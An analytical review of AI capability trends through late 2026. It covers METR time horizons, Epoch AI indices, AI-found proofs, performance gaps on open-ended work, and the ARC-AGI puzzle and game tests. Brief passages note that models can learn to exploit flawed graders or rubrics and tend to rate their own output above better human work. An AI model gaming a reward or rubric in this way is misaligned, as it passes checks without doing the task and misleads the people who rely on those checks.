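- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on which a straight line means exponential growth
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming

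On the first three, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. The main findings held up when it prepared the data in four ways, including one that stops a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

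This counts against the simple S-curve. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve of the Pennsylvania kind starts at its steepest and flattens throughout, so reasoning models, which came late, should have a shallower line than earlier models. The two-part model can fit this pattern because its reasoning curve adds a second period of rapid growth.

None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling. Two of them could have shown a drop in slope, and didn't, but Epoch AI didn't test whether a curve that levels off would have predicted better. The test also wasn't completely blind, since Epoch AI presumably thought of giving reasoning models their own line because it already knew that they had done well. The result is good evidence that growth sped up in 2024 and stayed fast into early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028.

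All three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hardest on those fields, and they could do so partly because a program can check the answers, which makes it easier to train models by RL and to build tests. Researchers therefore have long, consistent records mainly in the fields where RL works best, and their measures would probably show a speed-up even if progress in other fields had not sped up. Epoch AI says that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose results are harder to check, and that it would like to add tests from other fields.

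The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a programming test with automatic scoring, but a single straight line fitted its results best, so automatic checking isn't enough by itself for a change in slope to show up. The test's unusual restrictions may explain this. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Lewis suspects another possible explanation, that the tests changed along with the models. On some tests, scores rise gradually with ability, so a slightly better model scores slightly higher. On sharper tests, scores go from nearly all wrong to nearly all right over a narrow range of ability, so the same improvement produces a big jump. Lewis finds that the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index released since the start of 2024 are about 1.5 times as sharp as the older ones. Epoch AI's method tries to correct for sharpness, but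 it assumes that scores on every benchmark rise along a curve of the same basic shape. METR's test similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the horizon graph bends close to where the two groups meet. WeirdML is a single, less sharp test that has not changed, and its trend has no bend.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could produce the same pattern. The cause matters a great deal for the claim that AI itself began improving faster in 2024, but less for forecasts of time horizons. Models are now well past the short tasks, so the slope on longer tasks is the right one to extend, whether or not the earlier slope understated progress.

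*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses newer data, with results up to GPT-5.2, but even here four curves fit equally well: steady exponential growth, two kinds of faster growth, and an S-curve in the logarithm of the horizon. With steady exponential growth, models reach a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average. With one of the faster curves, they reach it at the end of 2029, and with the S-curve, they almost never reach even one month. A METR researcher objected that including older models, back to GPT-2, would probably rule out some of the curves. The author added them, and all four still fitted about equally well.

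### Alexander's rule for how long trends last

If the data don't show when a trend will end, a forecaster needs a default assumption. Alexander complains that sceptics often use a bad one. They correctly point out that every exponential ends, then assume that this one is ending now. He gives three examples of forecasts that failed this way. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, the World Energy Outlook kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off, and the Pennsylvania team made the same mistake with METR's graph. Alexander chose these forecasts because they failed, so they show that people can predict the end of a trend too early, but not how often they do.

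Alexander's alternative is Lindy's law: if we know nothing about what drives a trend, our best guess is that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning starts from the idea that we have come across the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted a years out of a total of T. If the moment is random, the fraction a/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than another s years if a/T is below a/(a + s), and the probability of this is simply a/(a + s). The probability that it ends within s years is the remainder:

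P = 1 − a / (a + s)

Alexander uses the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is 1 − 10/70, or 86%. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, when most people say the scaling era began. The trend has therefore lasted seven years, and the chance that it ends within another two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The median forecast is that it ends around 2033. Alexander gets the 22% by assuming a Pareto distribution, which leads to the same formula, but admits to not knowing what that assumption means for AI.

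The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts. The Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in April 2024, and Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon, on the data available at the time, to October 2024. Someone who wants to know how long the *current* pace will last should count from then. As of December 2026, the rule gives:

| Trend | Has lasted | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left |
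|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth since 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| Faster growth in Epoch AI's index | 2.7 years | 43% | 2.7 years |
| Faster growth in METR's horizon | 2.2 years | 48% | 2.2 years |

These figures are consistent because "ending" means something different in each row. In the first row, growth stops being exponential altogether. In the other two, the pace changes, but the rule doesn't predict whether growth returns to the older, slower exponential or speeds up again. Applying the rule to the original pace in early 2024 would have given about a 29% chance of a change within two years, and the pace later increased.

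The difference between the rows matters even over two years. If Astra's 40-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 4,000 hours, or two working years, by September 2028. If the doubling time immediately returns to seven months, it will reach about 430 hours, or two and a half working months. By the rule, the chance that the faster pace continues unchanged until then is close to even.

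There is good reason to doubt the rule, because we probably haven't come across this trend at a random moment. People started asking how long AI progress would last because progress had become dramatic, and more of them ask every year. If the number of people asking doubles each year until the trend ends, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the trend's final year, and the rule will be far too optimistic for most of them. Nobody knows whether interest in AI follows this pattern, but it has grown since 2019.

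The rule also forecasts how many years the trend will last without accounting for how much the horizon would have to grow in that time. Seven more years of doubling every seven months would take the horizon from 40 hours to about 80 working years. At the faster recent pace, it would reach about 200,000. METR already struggles to time tasks that take a person a week, so the measure would become meaningless long before the end of the median forecast.

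Finally, the rule is for people who know nothing about the process, and forecasters know quite a lot. The limited supply of AI chips is a reason to expect a change sooner than the rule implies, while AI systems that do part of the research could speed up progress. Alexander accepts that such knowledge should replace the rule wherever someone has it, and asks only that people who predict a slowdown set out their model, including its assumptions about data centres and algorithms. That is a fair demand, and it applies equally to anyone who expects the 3.6-month doubling to last until 2030. Under the rule, the chance that this faster growth in METR's horizon continues unchanged even to the start of 2030 is only about 40%.

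## Results in mathematics compared with open-ended work

Most of the measures on which progress sped up after 2024 come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Models did much worse on work that takes more judgement, according to results that Epoch AI, METR and OpenAI published that autumn. If this gap lasts, the fast progress seen so far covers only part of what AGI requires.

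### Problems solved in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, each with an answer that a program can check. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best model solved about 2%. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. GPT-6 Astra is also close to the maximum on the hardest version, so FrontierMath can measure little further progress.

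Open problems are a harder test, because there is no published solution for a model to have memorised. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to a September article in Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?* That adds up to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

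On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a stronger result, a proof of blowup with no outside force. They relied heavily on AI. Terence Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* also covers a companion proof, written with Matei Coiculescu, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the spacing of the prime numbers, appeared the same month and was also found with AI.

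In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post, the LessWrong user djbinder tried to measure the overall pace at which open problems were being solved. djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the new pace was 16 times as high. At that pace, the other 68 would be solved in about 13 months. The count can't exceed 100, so it can't show whether mathematical ability is growing exponentially.

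According to djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI does not mainly find counterexamples, which a large enough search can turn up without much insight. The Navier–Stokes result is roughly a counterexample, though, since it exhibits an ill-behaved flow.

### Whether models only recombine known answers

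The 2026 results show that LLMs can do more than return answers from their training data, because nobody had found these answers before. The results are still consistent with the common objection that LLMs only recombine what people have already written, if that means combining known techniques in new ways. But much of human mathematics fits the same description, and the objection gives no reason to expect a limit, since combining known techniques was evidently enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

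Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, argue that experts who examined the summer's mathematical results found them less novel than they had first looked. Both are long-standing critics of the field and co-wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Their argument has some force against individual announcements. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

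If Buckmaster is right, the OpenAI result is weaker evidence that agents can find a method by themselves. It would still show that they can turn a method into a complete proof within four days, which is a large part of what research mathematicians do. The broader case also no longer depends on one proof, because many other problems were solved in the same six months.

The results provide less evidence about whether AI can choose questions. People posed all of these problems, and a list of the most discussed ones can't include any that an AI thought of. Hassabis's Einstein test is different because it requires a system to develop a new theory from a puzzle, without a precise statement to prove. Individual announcements also don't show how often agents fail, because a company has little reason to publicise an 88-hour run that failed. djbinder's list is more informative here because it includes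 the 68 problems that nobody has solved.

OpenAI's result supports refinement in the broad sense. A system of thousands of cooperating agents and a proof checker is very different from a single model predicting text, but LLMs are still its core component.

### Results on work that takes judgement

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted tasks from five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric of what Epoch AI would expect of an employee. A model's score is the share of rubric items it meets, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

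The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. In its attempt at a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The code ran, and no automatic test would have caught the mistake, but a competent researcher would have suspected a problem. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, but it produced a cluttered chart, whereas a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

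In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmarks.

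A model can score 82% and still fail every task. If a task had ten rubric items and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten in only 14% of attempts. At 95% per item, it would meet all ten in 60%. A fairly modest improvement could therefore take a model from nearly always failing to usually passing, although the last few items are probably harder than the rest.

METR's November update to its time-horizon graph included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

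It may seem odd to test models on philosophy, but the task isolates a skill that research needs, which is telling a good objection from one that only sounds good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built a similar test from 951 critiques of short arguments, which experts rated for strength, correctness, clarity and so on. One argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

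1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique at or near zero, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the same critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength and full marks for correctness.

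Across the dataset, more capable models generally agreed better with the experts, but letting a model reason before it answered usually didn't help. This suggests that the reasoning skills models had learned from mathematics and code did not carry over well to philosophy, at least in 2025. The evidence is mixed, though. *ArgBench* (2026), which tested five families of LLMs on 46 existing tasks, also found that judging the quality of arguments was the hardest skill for them, but there step-by-step reasoning worked best.

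Philosophy has no answer key, so "correct" in these tests means agreeing with the raters, and one person rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Some of a model's apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, though the Aunt Dahlia case is clearer than most.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of employee-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users, which *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes as complex inference coding.

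### Why a checkable answer helps

The usual explanation for the gap is that RL needs a reward. A program can score a proof or code in seconds, but Newsroom America notes that RL is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

RL can still work with an unreliable grader. If a grader gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random, the average difference in reward between good and bad attempts shrinks to 40% of its true size. Training then needs roughly six times as many attempts to detect it (1/0.4<sup>2</sup> ≈ 6), which takes much more compute but is feasible. Systematic errors are worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards, and more attempts reinforce this. This is a danger if models do the grading. In Epoch AI's November test, models ranked their own output above better human work.

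Slow feedback is harder to overcome by spending more. A thousand rounds of training take about 17 hours if each takes a minute to score, but 500 years if each requires waiting six months to see whether a research direction succeeded. Developers can run many attempts in parallel, but each round can start only after the previous one has been scored.

Checking also matters after training. Consider a deliberately simple version of the Navier–Stokes search, in which 10,000 agents work separately and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a correct result. About 10 results will be correct and 9,990 wrong. How useful this is depends on who sorts them:

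| Judge | Correct results kept | Wrong results kept | Share of kept results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 9 | 999 | 1% |
| Right 99% of the time | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Right 99.9% of the time | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Proof checker | 10 | 0 | 100% |

With a proof checker, a developer can solve a problem that agents rarely get right by running more of them. Without one, running more agents mostly produces more wrong answers to read. Graders can be less accurate when success is common. If half of the results were correct, a grader that was right 90% of the time would make 90% of the accepted results correct. So better graders should help with routine open-ended work well before they help with rare breakthroughs.

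The explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, however. OpenAI's agents did badly on code that serves models, which a developer can test and time, but did well at monitoring a training run, which seems to require more judgement. Perhaps serving code is harder because it depends on knowing a large private system. Performance also varies among checkable fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Performance seems to depend on what a developer chooses to train for as well as on whether a program can check the results.

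### A lasting limit or a lag

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, takes a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They therefore call for institutional reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

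This is a considerable shift in emphasis from Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay on scaling myths. Their position also doesn't depend on the chasm being permanent, because even if models became as good at open-ended work as they are at proofs, companies would still need time to reorganise around them. The sceptical claim about AGI depends much more on the chasm lasting. If open-ended ability stopped improving, refined LLMs could go on solving famous problems and never become AGI in Legg's or Hassabis's sense.

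A single test can't separate a lasting limit from a lag, because both predict low scores today. Only results from two dates can help, and there are few of them. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR added a small number of tests of its own, one of which had the model conduct open-ended research and write a report. Naam argues that tests with mechanical scoring favour tidy tasks in the first place. The open-ended measures with two dates are:

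| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing evaluations, rated by METR | "clearly below the bar" (about November 2025) | "borderline above the bar" (November 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff work, Anthropic's Fable | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff work, OpenAI's Astra | 65% (October 2026) | 65% (November 2026) |

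Three of the four rows show a rise, which is evidence against the idea that RL-trained models can't improve where no program checks the answer. But METR's ratings are in words, so we can't tell how far apart they are, and the "bar" must be fairly low if models can reach it without producing a single evaluation that METR's staff would use. The Epoch AI rows are comparable only if the tasks and grading stayed the same. Their rounds were three weeks apart and mainly compare successive models, and the flat row shows that a new release doesn't always bring progress.

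Hong and colleagues mention an earlier attempt that supports the same conclusion. The previous February, Epoch AI's Anson Ho had tried to use AI to automate parts of his own job, and it failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

OpenAI's series is the most useful for estimating the speed of progress, because it gives a success rate for tasks of a fixed length. If success falls with length about as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% means that the 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal work went from about 40 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's recent rate. The October horizon was about a seventeenth of the 40 hours that METR's tasks give for GPT-6 Astra.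 The March horizon was about a nineteenth of the best METR result then, Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so by this estimate the gap was large but not growing.

The widening gap Naam found in data from the same company is for 80% success. Impossible or incomplete requests can hold down the 80% horizon while the 50% horizon keeps doubling, so both results can be right. The 50% estimate would be too optimistic if employees learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, and too pessimistic if they began handing over harder ones. Many of these tasks involve code that a program can test, so they are only partly open-ended.

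There is also some evidence that graders are improving. In Cooper and colleagues' test, generally more capable models were also better judges of arguments, so each generation could give the next a more reliable reward. Rubrics like Epoch AI's are another way to improve grading, since they break a vague standard into items that a person or a model can check. But someone has to write a rubric for every kind of work, which is the piecemeal process Ng describes, and a model may learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the work well.

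On this evidence, models seem more likely to lag on open-ended work than to hit a lasting limit when a competent person can judge the result within hours, as with a chart, a report or a short experiment. A lasting limit remains quite plausible for choosing research directions, which takes months or years to judge and for which nobody has a comparable series of measurements over time. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

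If OpenAI's agents keep improving at the pace its figures show for March to October 2026, they will complete about 70% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by May 2027. If the rate is still near 50% by then, that would be good evidence that the gap between mathematics and open-ended work is more than a lag, provided that employees were still giving the agents the same kinds of tasks.

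## The ARC-AGI tests of learning new tasks

Developers have trained models heavily on mathematics and programming, so success there may show little about how models handle tasks they have never practised. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles to measure that directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the test as ARC-AGI (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) and has added two harder versions. LLMs scored close to zero on each version when it was new, but by November 2026 the best ones scored over 95% on all three.

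### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skills. Very roughly, the 2019 definition averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two chess programs have the same built-in knowledge and are equally skilled, but one needed 500 practice games to reach that level and the other needed 5 million. The first is far more intelligent. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI*, Chollet compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

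By this definition, a developer can give a model skill by training it on more data. An LLM trained on thousands of law exams may pass the next one because it resembles the others, then fail at a much simpler task that resembles nothing in its training data. In an August 2024 talk, summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet argued that LLMs can't scale to AGI and that their apparent progress in weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes.

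ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed enormous amounts of training for each job could meet OpenAI's economic definition without meeting this one.

### The two versions with grid puzzles

In one puzzle from the first version, each example is a pair of coloured grids. The first grid has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that every black area the lines completely enclose has turned yellow. After a few such pairs, the solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every square correct. Most people see the rule quickly. The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers helps little.

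| Version | Launch | People | Best model around launch | Best model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 85% | 0% (GPT-3, in 2020) | 98.5% (at least ten models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 60% | 1–2% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% by construction | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. Four years of larger pretraining runs raised LLMs' scores on the first version from 0% with GPT-3 to about 5% with GPT-4o, roughly as Chollet's argument implies. Three other methods then raised the scores further.

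The first was search over programs. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had an LLM guess the rule for each puzzle by writing thousands of short programs. Software ran them on the examples and discarded those that gave wrong outputs. If a model writes the right program once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts will include it 99% of the time, and the examples provide an automatic check that open-ended work lacks. Greenblatt reached 43%, and in December Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% by having the model improve its best programs over several generations. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a copy of ARC Prize's own list, gives costs of $40,000 and $2,900 for the two runs respectively, or $400 and $29 per puzzle on a set of 100. Both systems count as refinement because the LLM was still their core, although most of the effort went into the search around it.

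The second method was training during the test, in which a network adjusts its parameters on the examples in the test puzzles before answering. Some competitors did this with language models, but it also works without one. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It saw only ARC puzzles, including the test examples but not the test answers. The whole run cost 67 cents. The network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, though another with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, later reached 36% on that version's public leaderboard. These networks are not refined LLMs. They show that a network can learn a fair number of these rules without a trillion words of text, which is a point in favour of Chollet's emphasis on efficiency.

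Reasoning models made the largest jump in scores. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, using a great deal of computing on each puzzle. Like o1, o3 was a refined LLM in the broad sense.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize made puzzles that combine several rules, or in which the context determines which rule applies. The average person's score fell by about 25 points, while o3's fell to 1–2%. That looked like strong support for Chollet, because a system that had learned to work out new rules should have been able to handle harder combinations of them.

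The support did not last long. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025), and the company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 a puzzle with a "refinement loop" around Gemini 3 Pro. In such a loop, a model proposes a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly gets feedback and revises it. In the annual competition, where entrants have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, the winning score was 24%, at about $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

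A year later, the winner of the same competition scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used an open LLM with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four fairly modest graphics chips. Separate agents wrote and tested programs, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. The entry scored 87% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours, and Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single idea.

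Some of the improvement probably came from familiarity with ARC puzzles. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini 3 model, given grids of numbers, reasoned about them using ARC's colours, though nobody had mentioned colours. Google's training data must have included a lot of ARC material. This gave the model more practice than the people it was compared with, though it wasn't just memorising, since the hidden puzzles have rules it hadn't seen.

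### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules, the goal or what the coloured shapes are. Later levels build on earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. When Astra could run its own code, it first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols and for checking its predictions against what happened.

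The score depends on efficiency as well as success. On each level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions with the median among people who completed that level. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that ARC Prize squares the ratio, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Using fewer actions than the human median earns no extra credit. The human score of 100% is therefore based on people who completed the levels, and an average person who got stuck on some of them would score less.

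At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI, while eWeek reported 0.37% for the best model. Scores stayed below 1% into May. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the same kind of conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects the model to the game).

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it decides to write. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that these two features tripled GPT-5.6's score. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats all companies'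 models alike, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard harness, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

Others got similar gains without changing a model's parameters. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. The 99% is weaker evidence than Astra's score on hidden games, because anyone can study the public games while designing a harness, and the team used a stronger model to rerun games that had gone badly. All of these systems are still refined LLMs. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% also came with a new model, so the software around the model explains only part of it.

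Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize doesn't publish a cost per game, but eWeek counts 135 games, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that 25 of them are public. The hidden set Astra played therefore has at most 110 games, so each cost at least $170 on average. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. Under the standard harness, Astra cost less to run when it thought longer. It scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its maximum setting and 38.6% for $48,090 at its medium setting.

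Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. This is close to the result Chollet's 2019 definition requires, and ARC Prize admits it had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. But the score counts only experience gained inside the game. The definition also counts all prior training, and by that measure an LLM is still far less efficient than a person.

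The results of cheaper models may be a sign that this matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but very different ones on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). Different harnesses could explain the whole gap, since Astra on its low reasoning setting scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98% with the provider adapter. Even so, under the conditions ARC Prize used, Inkling 2 Small did well on the puzzles and failed almost completely at the games, whereas a person who can do the puzzles can generally also play the games.

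### Whether the target keeps moving

A commenter in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that once LLMs beat ARC-AGI-3, Chollet would accuse companies of gaming it and release ARC-AGI-4. ARC Prize does plan to launch a fourth version in early 2027. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains more broadly that independent critics keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence.

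Another user in the thread replied that Chollet never pretended otherwise. When the third version came out, Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, announced that new ones would follow yearly up to a fifth, and described the series as a measure of the largest remaining gap between people and AI, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). ARC Prize also said then that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

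This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith. But nobody would release a version that current models could already solve, so a score near zero at launch is partly a result of how the designers choose the tasks. Sceptics therefore can't treat each new low score as evidence that LLMs are at a dead end. How long a version lasts is more informative. The first lasted five years before o3 beat it. Fable 5 passed 85% on the second within 15 months, and the third lasted just over five months. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By that standard AI is getting closer to AGI, though three versions are too few for a forecast.

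ARC-AGI-4 may not fit that standard. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people invent things in small ways, such as when they improvise a tool or make up a game. If the tasks require that kind of invention, the series will keep its original purpose. If most people can't do them, the critics will be right, because ARC Prize will have raised the standard from what an ordinary person can do to what an exceptional person can do.

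Chollet's view has changed more than some coverage suggests. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", but he made it in 2024, before reasoning models. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize was calling reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs". Its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed, calls the model a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success at them is little evidence of ability at open-ended work.

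Anyone who took the August 2024 talk as a reason to expect OpenAI's models to keep failing at unfamiliar puzzles was proved wrong within four months. Chollet can still argue that plain LLMs would never have succeeded on these tests, because ARC Prize treats reasoning systems as a new technology.

### Learning that lasts

People spent about ten minutes on each ARC-AGI-3 game. Someone who has played tu93 will probably be better at it a month later, and at other maze games too. Astra won't be, unless it is given its old notes, because its parameters don't change when it plays. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning.

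The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that LLMs' inability to learn on the job is a bigger obstacle to automating office work than any lack of raw intelligence. New employees are often not much use at first. They become valuable over months by learning how the organisation works and correcting their own small mistakes, whereas an LLM starts each session with the same abilities it had in the first.

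Most 2026 work on ARC-AGI-3 tries to supply this with better notes. The agents in Frieder's system keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, which remain available when the model reaches the limit of the text it can hold at once. They scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Alexis Fox and colleagues won ARC Prize's 2026 paper award for a method that stores everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code.

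Notes can help a lot in a job that consists mainly of facts and procedures. But an agent that wrote 2,000 tokens of notes every working day would exceed K2-Horizon's limit of 512,000 tokens in about a year. It would then have to search or summarise them, and might miss something important. The harder problem is that notes can't convey skill that nobody can put into words. For example, a beginner can't become a strong chess player just by carefully reading another player's notebook.

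Changing the parameters could capture that kind of skill. Vakde's network changes its parameters during the test, but it has no other knowledge to preserve. An LLM that adjusts itself to one customer's work may get worse at other things, and its developer would have to check a model that keeps changing after the safety tests. Frieder uses a slower method, which records exactly what the agents did so that RL can use the records later, then loads the improved parameters into a new run. A company could do the same with its customers' work and release an update every few weeks. All its users would then benefit from the general skills the agents had learned, but an agent at one firm would still need notes on whatever is specific to that firm.

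## LeCun's argument for world models instead of language models

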